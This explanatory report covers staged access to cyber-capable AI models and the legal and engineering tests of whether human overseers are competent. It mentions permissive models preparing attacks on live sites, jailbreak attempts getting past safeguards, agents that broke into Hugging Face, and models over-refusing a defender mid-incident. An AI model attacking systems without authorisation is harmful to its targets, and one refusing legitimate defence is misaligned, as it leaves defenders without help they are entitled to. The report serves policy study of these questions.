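
OpenAI began the programme, then called Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. Researchers who wanted a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invite-only scheme. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company hoped that very few users would need to join the programme, since it was still adjusting the filters that blocked legitimate work.

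In April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to do more to authenticate themselves as defenders, and gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company at first limited the model to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but a company that gives some defenders a better tool months before others does pick winners for a while, even if it would like everyone to have the tool eventually.

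By May, there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how each handled similar requests. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack on the live site. OpenAI trained this model mainly to be more permissive and said it wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the extra checks mostly controlled who could use a more permissive model, rather than who could use new capabilities.

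OpenAI expected to widen access as it got better at verifying organisations, limiting them to approved uses and detecting misuse. It wanted more confidence about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had permission. These are all questions of trust, and the requirements that followed also concerned trust. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, while organisations could instead attest that their sign-in systems resisted phishing. In August, when OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers, it announced that all individual users would need hardware keys. It later gave existing users until 1 October to comply.

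The programme had meanwhile grown well beyond a small pilot. By November, thousands of security professionals were taking part, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

### Who got Astra's full capabilities first?

OpenAI took more care with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level in its safety framework at which it requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

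On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met this standard, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a staged release. The public would get Astra with its safeguards on, while a small group of testers, and later Daybreak Blue customers, would get it for advanced security work.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. They included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI wouldn't name them. The company planned to watch how the model performed in this group and to widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", meaning it could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse.

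That condition applies to the model, so better training or staffing at the hospital would not have met it. OpenAI was waiting to see whether its own safeguards could block attackers without blocking too many defenders. Some results before release were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Forlini points out that the other 8.5% got through. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted. But it did not say what rate of wrongful refusals or successful misuse would count as the right calibration, so nobody outside the company could tell when Astra had reached it.

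The wider release was still incomplete after GPT-6 Cyber came out in November. Red customers had reduced refusals on Astra, but Blue users had them only if their organisation had Red approval. OpenAI said it was still working to extend them to other Blue users. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, even Blue users in Red-approved organisations needed Red switched on to get reduced refusals.

OpenAI similarly staged the release of GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. According to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, OpenAI gave it first to a limited group of Red customers and planned to offer it to all Red customers over the following weeks. The new conditions included further identity and account security requirements and more monitoring.

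Ordinary Astra users don't have to apply for anything, but the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. A monitor also checks whether Astra is doing something nobody authorised, and it can pause the task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while a task running through the API stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these interruptions can affect work unrelated to security. A user who has already dismissed several false alarms may approve the next action without reading it, and OpenAI's published conditions for using Astra don't include any test of whether people review such actions well.

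### Anthropic's early users

Anthropic also began by giving its Mythos model to a small group. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, called the model a limited preview. She said many of the companies with access were using it to look for flaws, try out defensive procedures and learn what such models could do. Access was therefore partly a way for them to get ready, which supports the argument that people need to use a system to prepare for it. Her account doesn't show how much safer the companies became.

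The preview group could also lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, for everyone. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a group of US organisations with separate government approval (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*).

Anthropic separately runs a verification scheme for security professionals, which its users call CVP. Defenders outside such schemes can be refused help during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response. According to Forlini, the models were too cautious and refused, so the company turned to an open-source Chinese model. A verification process that takes days is little help to a victim who applies during an attack, so hospitals and other likely targets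 would do better to apply beforehand.

### Refusals without reasons

Some applicants complain that they can't find out why OpenAI turned them down. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher at a large company describes applying as an individual. Persona accepted his documents, but OpenAI's page said it couldn't verify his identity or his account was ineligible. Anthropic's scheme had verified him at once. He suspected a bug, arguing that the page wouldn't have told him to retry if OpenAI had denied his application. He later added that a teammate had got in after a few tries on different devices.

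OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the process allowed no retries or appeals. When he complained again, they moved the discussion to a private support ticket. In another forum thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reports that OpenAI had approved him but removed him when his paid plan lapsed. After he subscribed again, he got the same message, although his identity hadn't changed.

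Two forum posts can't show how often this happens, and people approved without trouble have little reason to post. But OpenAI has since admitted to a technical error in its verification of individuals and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

The current rules are slightly more generous than the forum reply, because applicants may try again if the system offers another attempt. Support still can't overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it, and OpenAI doesn't describe any independent appeal.

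OpenAI has a plausible reason to keep some of its criteria private, since an attacker who knew exactly what makes an account look suspicious could create one that avoided those signs. That would hardly justify refusing to tell an applicant whether the problem was his passport, his payment plan or a software error. Secrecy is also harder to defend for a competence test than for a trust check. Studying the criteria for a trust check may only teach people to appear trustworthy, but anyone who practises spotting a model's mistakes until she passes an unseen test has probably become better at it.

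## What do laws and public bodies require of users and overseers?

OpenAI publishes no test of whether Daybreak customers can judge the model's work. Lawmakers have mostly left deployers to check that users are competent. An EU rule and a US rule both require trained staff, but neither sets a pass mark. In the European Union, a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system will have to assign competent, trained people to oversee it, but not before December 2027. US federal agencies already have to train and assess the people who operate their most consequential systems, and have to stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements.

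### Is the triage tool high-risk?

Most of the EU AI Act's duties about human competence apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage.

A product that ranks emergency patients by urgency is therefore high-risk. A tool that only tidies the wording of a nurse's finished note might not be, because the Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks. The developer decides whether its product qualifies for this exemption. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, still requires the developer to document its reasoning before selling the product, and national authorities can ask to see it.

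A hospital that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank patients becomes the provider of a new high-risk system under Article 25 if nobody sold the chatbot for that purpose. It then has a developer's duties as well as a deployer's. The Omnibus requires the original developer to help, for example by disclosing known failure modes and giving the hospital access for testing. But the developer is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers of general-purpose models have an obvious reason to put that prohibition in their terms, and a hospital that ignored it would have to find the model's faults without the developer's help.

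### A weaker duty of AI literacy

Article 4 applies to every developer and deployer, whatever the level of risk. Since 2 February 2025 it has required them to address AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. At first they had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy.

The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on the organisation's behalf. The measures must take account of what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee a particular level of literacy in any individual. The new text took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

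A hospital that runs a sensible course could therefore comply even if half its nurses failed the test at the end. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on smaller firms and reports that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation. Those reasons may be fair for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but the new wording also covers hospitals.

Article 4 doesn't stop anyone from deploying a system. A training record would probably be enough to show compliance, and the Commission has to publish practical examples. Penalties for a hospital depend on national law, because the Act's main list of finable breaches leaves out Article 4. But the EU's AI Office supervises many of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and the Omnibus allows it to fine those companies for breaches that aren't on the list.

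### What the developer has to do before selling

Articles 9, 13 and 14 apply to the developer of a high-risk system, which has to comply before putting the system on the market.

Article 9 requires the developer to reduce risks in a set order. It has to design them out as far as is technically feasible, then control those it can't remove, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Throughout, it has to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer. This order limits how far a developer can rely on skilled staff instead of fixing faults. If it could feasibly stop a triage tool from inventing drug allergies, it shouldn't leave the fault in and count on nurses to notice. But the developer only has to make a reasonable assumption about the nurses, and Article 9 doesn't require it to check that assumption on the ward.

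Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures people need to take to oversee it. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow these instructions, so a developer might be able to create a readiness gate by stating in them that only nurses who have passed a given exercise may use the tool. It is unclear how far such a condition would be enforceable, since the Act also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

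Article 14 requires AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system has to enable overseers to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They also have to be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. An on-screen warning might be enough to make a nurse aware that people trust machines too much, but she could still sign a wrong draft after reading it. Article 14 doesn't require the developer to show that she would catch the error.

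The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, a deployer may not act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act defines "competence" no better here than elsewhere.

For most Annex III systems, including those used for triage, the developer assesses its own compliance. The exception is biometric systems, which an outside body may have to assess. Many medical devices also go through an outside assessment.

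### What the hospital has to do

The main rule on human competence, Article 26(2), requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The Omnibus did not change this wording.

The hospital doesn't need anyone to approve its overseers before it starts using the system. If it had no overseers, it would be in breach from the first day, but an authority might not find out until it inspected the hospital or investigated an accident. Article 26 also requires the hospital to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If staff have reason to think the system may be dangerous even when they follow the instructions, the hospital must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authority.

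Some of the hospital's duties do come before first use. It must tell affected workers and their representatives about the system. A public hospital must also check that the system is in the EU database, and can't use it if it isn't. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights, describe how staff will oversee it, and send the results to the authority. This is the closest the Act comes to an organisational readiness gate for deployers. But the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment, so a hospital could file a weak plan and go ahead.

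The table shows what each duty would mean in practice. The Act does not specify how to prove competence, so the evidence column lists the records an inspector would most likely want.

| Duty | Applies from | Does it block use? | Likely evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: support AI literacy | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 | No | Course materials and attendance records | National authority, or the AI Office for many companies that build on their own models |
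| Article 9: consider the deployer's expected knowledge and training | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Yes, the developer can't lawfully sell without it | Risk file stating who the expected users are | Usually the developer; an outside body for some products |
| Article 13: instructions for use | Same dates | Yes, as above | Instructions that cover accuracy, limits and oversight | As above |
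| Article 14: design for oversight | Same dates | Yes, as above | Design documents, trials with users, a working stop control | As above |
| Article 26: assign competent overseers | Same dates | No prior approval, but binding from first use | Named staff, training records, rotas, written authority to stop the system | National authority, usually afterwards |

Breaching the duties in the last four rows can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although each country decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies.

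These duties may not apply to older systems for years. If a developer lawfully sells the first copy of a triage product before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules don't apply to any copy, including those sold later, until the product's design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy the product in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For products built on language models, the exemption could last for months or for years depending on how often a model update counts as a significant design change, which is hard to predict.

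### What counts as competence?

The Act does not define "competence" or specify hours of training, a qualification, an exam, or a share of errors that an overseer has to catch. Its preamble mentions an adequate level of AI literacy, but that doesn't help much now that Article 4 requires no particular level.

Suppose one hospital shows its senior nurses a 20-minute video. Another tests them on old cases with planted errors and appoints only those who do well. Both could claim that their overseers are competent and trained. An inspector might doubt the first hospital's claim, but the Act sets no numerical standard to judge it against.

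Authority is easier to verify, because an inspector can check a written rule and a staff rota to see whether someone on the night shift may turn the system off. Support is in between, because the inspector can count staff but has no standard for how many drafts one nurse can properly review in an hour.

The Commission may fill some of these gaps. The Omnibus now requires it to issue guidelines on Article 26, but sets no date for them. The European Parliament and Council want supporting guidance and standards ready in time for the new deadlines, and they postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards were late. If the guidelines only repeat that overseers need suitable training, hospitals will still have to write their own tests.

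### Staged access in the EU Code of Practice

The duties above apply to systems with a particular use. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They can show how they do this by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025.

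The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to use appropriate safety measures. One example it gives is staged access to the model. A developer might limit API access to vetted users, widen access as monitoring after release produces results, or hold back the weights at first. Other examples are filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse some requests.

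Staged access is therefore optional. A developer that can keep the risk acceptable by other means may release its model to everyone on the first day. The Code also leaves vetting to the developer and doesn't specify whether it should cover identity, purpose or skill. Either Daybreak's trust checks or a competence test would qualify. Since this part of the Code addresses large-scale harm, much of it from misuse, developers will probably choose trust checks.

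Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it when it was released. The European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having limited legal effect, and following one creates no legal presumption that a developer has complied with the Act. But the underlying duties are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, including by requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

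### The US rule for federal agencies

The US government has a rule that comes closer to a readiness gate, though it covers only the government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). OMB told federal agencies to adopt AI faster but set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, even if a person reviews the decision.

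At a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital, a system that diagnoses patients is presumed high-impact. An official can conclude that a particular tool isn't, but must put the reasons in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

For each high-impact use, an agency has to do the following:

- test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect its real use
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system has to review
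- monitor the system for poor performance and harm
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

The training must prepare operators to interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. It must be periodic and specific to both the system and how the agency uses it, so a general course on chatbots wouldn't be enough for a triage nurse. These requirements are much more exact than Article 4 of the EU Act. Because they cover acting on the output, they might also apply to the doctor who only reads the note.

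M-25-21 also requires "assessment" of operators, but it doesn't describe the assessment or say how well an operator has to do, so a ten-question quiz might be enough.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply. An agency that has never trained its operators should therefore switch the system off, even if the system works perfectly. Article 26 of the EU Act, by contrast, explicitly requires a hospital to suspend a system that may be dangerous, but not one whose overseer turns out to be unqualified.

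Vought allows two exceptions to the practices, one of which is for pilots. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the people involved can opt out where possible. The agency still has to apply the practices where practicable, but it can let a few nurses learn by using the tool first.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but must find in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground could cover an agency with a long queue of patients and no time to train anyone, though training may matter most in that situation. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still justified. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver,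 or state that it has none.

These summaries, along with the agencies' annual inventories of AI uses, are the main public evidence of what has happened since the deadline. They show which agencies waived operator training but reveal little about how well the others trained their operators, because agencies don't have to publish course materials, test scores or the number of people who failed. An agency with no waivers might have excellent operators, or it might have judged its own training sufficient. OMB can ask for the documents, but no outside body has to check them, and the memo gives the public no rights enforceable in court.

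M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" partly as a change to an AI system that makes previous evaluations, training or documentation misleading. After such a change, an agency has to reassess the system's impact, but the memo doesn't expressly require the agency to retrain operators before they continue using the system.

Neither the US rule (M-25-21) nor the EU Act would help much with the military crews Browne and Bailey have in mind. The US rule excludes AI used as part of a national security system, and the EU Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

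### Training as the price of a login

An employer can set a simpler condition by requiring staff to complete training before they use a chatbot. In October 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security allowed staff to use commercial tools such as ChatGPT for work if they first completed training and got their supervisor's approval. An employer can easily enforce this kind of readiness gate by checking training records, but like other completion records, they are weak evidence of competence. The rule also can't stop employees from using the same chatbot on their own phones.

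Estonia's AI Leap programme gives chatbots to teachers and to pupils in the last years of school, starting with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11. Early plans differed on whether teachers would start before pupils. Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching* gave 1 September 2025 as the start of access for both. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* described a plan to train teachers by autumn 2025 and give pupils access afterwards.

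Teachers got access first, receiving premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025 along with a support programme, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. In October, The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reported that pupils still had no access outside a few pilot schools. *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that nearly 20,000 pupils had chatbots adapted for learning by June 2026.

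In *For whom and when*, AI Leap promised teachers a learning community in every school and an online forum for sharing materials, as well as training. The programme trained two lead teachers in each school to run the communities, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Teachers could then compare what worked in their classrooms.

That order gave teachers a head start of several months, but it doesn't show that every teacher was ready. Apolitical reports that only 71% had activated their premium accounts by March 2026, up from 59% in December. Activation is a rough measure of readiness, since a teacher might attend the training but prefer another chatbot, or activate an account and never use it. Still, if pupils' access had depended on each teacher's familiarity with the tools, the 29% who hadn't activated their accounts would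 have been a serious obstacle. The programme seems to have prepared schools as institutions and then opened access on a national timetable. Teachers got ChatGPT at the start of their support programme, and Eesti Elu, an Estonian-Canadian newspaper, notes that they were free to decide how to use it in class.

Estonia's firmest conditions concerned the product. Before pupils could use a chatbot in school, its supplier had to keep their conversations out of model training, and the app had to detect signs of distress and direct pupils to Estonian support services. A ministry can write such conditions into a contract and refuse the product if the supplier doesn't meet them. Withholding chatbots from a class because one teacher wasn't ready would be much harder, especially since Shah reports that pupils were already using them for homework and officials considered a ban impractical.

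## How can readiness be written as a testable criterion?

Before a hospital can test a nurse for "competence", someone has to decide what a competent nurse does. The EU AI Act and the US memorandum largely leave that decision to deployers. The hospital needs a criterion that two assessors could apply to the same nurse with the same result, such as catching at least nine in ten dangerous errors in drafts from a particular version of the model. Hospitals can borrow some methods from the detailed scale engineers use to judge whether equipment is ready for people to use, although that scale wasn't designed to certify nurses.

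### The Human Readiness Level scale

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) publishes the scale as a US national standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) lists the scale's nine levels in three phases: research (levels 1 to 3), demonstration (4 to 6), and full-scale testing and use (7 to 9). The right-hand column of the table applies each level to a triage tool.

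| Level | What the developer has done | Example for a triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported the basic human characteristics and behaviour that matter | Studied how nurses take notes and where they slip |
| 2 | Defined human-centred concepts and guidelines | Sketched how nurse and model would share the work |
| 3 | Set requirements for human performance and interaction | Required that draft and vital signs fit on one screen |
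| 4 | Completed modelling, tests of parts of the task, and comparisons of designs | Had nurses check the allergy field in rough prototypes |
| 5 | Evaluated prototypes in realistic simulations of parts of the task | Had nurses correct drafts for recorded cases |
| 6 | Demonstrated a mature design in a high-fidelity simulation or the real setting | Ran a simulated shift |
| 7 | Fully tested the design in the working environment with representative users | Tested it with triage nurses in an emergency department |
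| 8 | Tested the finished system in real operations and obtained approval | Completed trials of the final product on real shifts |
| 9 | Seen the system succeed across its full range of conditions, with systematic monitoring of human performance | Tracked nurses' errors through nights, holidays and winter surges |

A company that tested its triage tool only on its own office staff could not claim level 7, because those people aren't triage nurses and an office isn't an emergency department. Level 8 requires the finished product, and level 9 requires someone to keep measuring how people perform for as long as they use it. HFES recommends that developers start involving representative users by level 5 at the latest.

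Assessors work through yes/no questions at each level. The version Salazar and colleagues describe had 74 questions, including one about whether the developer had identified the key characteristics of potential users. Each level also has exit criteria and a list of the evidence that would meet them.

Each human readiness level corresponds to a technology readiness level. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* gives level 4 as an example. On the technology scale, engineers at this level check in a laboratory that components work. On the human scale, they try out candidate designs with models and partial tasks. A manager can compare a system's levels on the two scales. If a triage tool is at level 8 for technology and level 4 for human readiness, the software is nearly finished but nurses have only tried parts of it.

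The US Department of Defense adopted the scale in August 2025, according to a notice from its research and engineering office, *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (USD(R&E), 2025). There is less evidence that different assessors would give a system the same rating. Salazar and colleagues describe a small trial in which raters looked for the first question that would have exposed a known design problem, but they don't report how well the raters agreed. Handley, in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, writes that the standard defines the levels but gives no process for producing the data, and that many organisations have no formal process of their own.

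HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) rates the technology, not its users. If a triage tool is rated level 8, it has worked in tests with nurses similar to those at the hospital considering it. The rating would stay the same if the hospital hired new nurses or filled its night shift with agency staff who had never seen the tool. A hospital could reasonably require level 8 before buying a tool, but it would still have to test its own staff.

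### What changes when the system contains AI

Yalim and Handley propose that an AI system should pass a technical check and a social check at every level. Their example is a model that ranks repairs by priority for maintenance staff. At level 5, engineers would confirm in a simulation that the model's rankings agree with expert judgment, and maintenance staff would use those rankings to prioritise simulated jobs. At level 7, engineers would measure the model's errors on live records, and staff would test the complete system on both routine and emergency work.

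Yalim and Handley, like Browne and Bailey, want a new assessment after every significant update to the model, and also when staff roles or procedures change. They admit that deciding which updates are significant is subjective, particularly when a model learns continuously.

Yalim and Handley acknowledge other weaknesses. Many of the social checks, such as whether staff trust the model to the right degree, have no standard measure. Operators may become complacent once a system is mature, and the planned checks may not detect this. Language models are especially difficult because their output is unpredictable, and they think the framework may need to be fundamentally rethought for these models. They also say there is no robust evidence yet of how much the scale reduces human error.

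HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025) announces a planned standard, Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation (HAISTE), that would address the missing measures more directly. The standard is for developers, testers, researchers and certification bodies. Testers would examine whether people can achieve their goals with the AI, whether they notice and respond properly when it is wrong, and whether its presence worsens their own performance. HAISTE would also cover people who rely on an AI's output without operating it, such as the doctor who reads the triage note. It would not cover tests of the AI alone, software security, privacy or legal compliance.

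The HAISTE working group, 12 people from the US Department of Defense, industry and academia, started in October 2024 and by August 2025 had focused on an outline. The planned sections include scenarios, metrics, training, and testing across the human readiness levels. HFES invited interested organisations to join the review by September 2025 but announced no publication date. HFES describes the document as industry guidance, so the finished version may leave pass marks to whoever uses it.

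### What a complete criterion has to fix

Until such a standard exists, a deployer has to write its own criterion. It should settle eight things in advance:

- **Population:** who has to pass, and whether the result applies to each person or to the group
- **Task:** what they do with the system, and what counts as an error
- **Conditions:** where they do it, how fast, and with what interruptions
- **Model version:** which model, instructions and screen design they use
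- **Measure:** what the assessor counts
- **Threshold:** what result is good enough
- **Sample size:** how many people and cases the assessor needs
- **Expiry:** when the result stops being valid

Leaving out any one of these lets the deployer pass people who aren't ready. For example, a hospital could test its nurses in a quiet classroom if the criterion doesn't specify the test conditions, or stop testing after a lucky run if it doesn't specify the sample size.

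### Catching wrong drafts and keeping right ones

The hospital can start by counting which drafts a nurse rejects, meaning that she corrects or discards them:

catch rate = wrong drafts rejected ÷ all wrong drafts

false-rejection rate = right drafts rejected ÷ all right drafts

Suppose a test has 200 drafts, 20 of them wrong. A nurse who rejects all 200 without reading them has a catch rate of 100%, which would be a perfect score if the hospital looked only at that number. But her false-rejection rate is also 100%. A nurse who signs every draft scores 0% on both measures, and one who rejects half the drafts at random will score about 50% on both. Subtracting the false-rejection rate from the catch rate gives roughly zero for all three, because none of them is telling right drafts from wrong ones.

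The false-rejection rate matters more when the model is usually right. Suppose that 2% of drafts are wrong, and a nurse has a catch rate of 90% and a false-rejection rate of 10%. In 1,000 drafts, she catches 18 of the 20 wrong ones but also rejects 98 right ones. If she rewrites those 98 accurately, the hospital loses only her time. If she introduces a dangerous mistake into even a quarter of them, she does more harm than good. The hospital should therefore also count the right drafts that become dangerously wrong after she edits them.

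### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers have more elaborate measures that separate the AI's influence from the person's own ability. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten studies used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which a person over-relies if they end up with the AI's wrong answer and under-relies if they end up with a wrong answer when the AI was right. This method can't distinguish a nurse who gave in to the AI from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

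Another ten studies used the "appropriateness" view, which solves this problem by having people decide twice, before and after they see the AI's advice. It considers only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both:

| First judgment | AI's advice | Final decision | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
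| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Two formulas follow from these patterns:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

For example, a nurse might assign an urgency level to each of 200 recorded patients and then see the model's suggestion. In 20 cases she is wrong and the model is right, and she switches to the model's answer in 15 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In 10 cases she is right and the model is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 6, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. Always following the model would give her 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and always ignoring it would reverse those scores. As with catching and rejecting drafts, she can't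 do well on both measures by following a blanket policy.

Raees and Papangelis also give formulas that divide by all the initial disagreements. Over-reliance is the share of disagreements in which a person abandons a correct answer for a wrong one because of the AI, here 4 out of 30, or 13%. Under-reliance is the share in which she ends up wrong even though the AI was right, here 5 out of 30, or 17%. Both rates depend on how often her initial answers and the model's are wrong, so two hospitals can't easily compare them.

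The remaining two studies used the "dominance" view, which classes each outcome as beneficial or detrimental and also includes cases where the person and the AI agreed at first. These cases matter in triage because the nurse and the model may both overlook a penicillin allergy. The two relative measures leave that case out, although the patient is in as much danger as before, while the catch rate counts it as a miss. A hospital would do better to base its pass mark on the catch rate and use the relative measures to see why a nurse failed.

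Raees and Papangelis conclude that subjective ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, so asking nurses how much they trust the model, though easier, is not an adequate test. The hospital can't take a pass mark from published results either, because participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, often recruited online, and seven studies used simulated AI. Most of the tasks, such as classifying a bird, also had a fixed right answer. A triage note can be partly right, so the hospital has to decide what makes a draft wrong before it can count wrong drafts.

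### How many people and how many drafts?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually expects a medical device maker to test its product with at least 15 people from each group of intended users. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n testers will run into it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expression in brackets is the chance that one tester avoids the problem, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n testers do. With 15 testers, a problem that affects 10% of users will show up about 79% of the time, because 1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79. A problem that affects 5% will show up about 54% of the time, and one that affects 1% only about 14% of the time.

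Fifteen nurses is a sensible number for finding out that the allergy field is hard to see, but too few to show that a problem is rare. If none of the 15 has the problem, the hospital can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 18% of nurses.

Proving a low miss rate takes more work. Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that a nurse misses fewer than 5% of wrong drafts. If her true miss rate were 5%, she would catch n wrong drafts in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% for the first time at n = 59, so she has to catch 59 wrong drafts without a single miss. If the hospital allows a few misses, it needs a longer test:

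| Misses allowed | Wrong drafts needed | Chance that a nurse with a true miss rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |

The shorter test fails most nurses whose true miss rate is 2%, well within the standard. The longer test fails fewer of them, but if one draft in five is wrong, each nurse would have to read 765 drafts. At three minutes each, that would take more than 38 hours. A hospital that wants to certify every nurse individually has to accept a looser standard, a lot of testing, or frequent failures by good nurses.

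Pooling results from many nurses makes the numbers manageable, but it measures the department rather than each nurse. If 59 nurses each catch one wrong draft, the hospital has learned very little about any one of them. The department's average could also be good even if a few nurses are careless.

AI models that imitate nurses would be a poor way to enlarge the sample. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend simulated users for quick early tests of human-AI teams, but not as a substitute for real people, since current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the diversity of actual users. They would reserve the more expensive tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment, and a triage tool that is about to enter use is one of these.

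### A criterion for the triage nurses

A hospital with 40 triage nurses could combine a standard for the department with a minimum for each nurse. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to adjust them to its own patients and risks.

| Element | The hospital's criterion |
|---|---|
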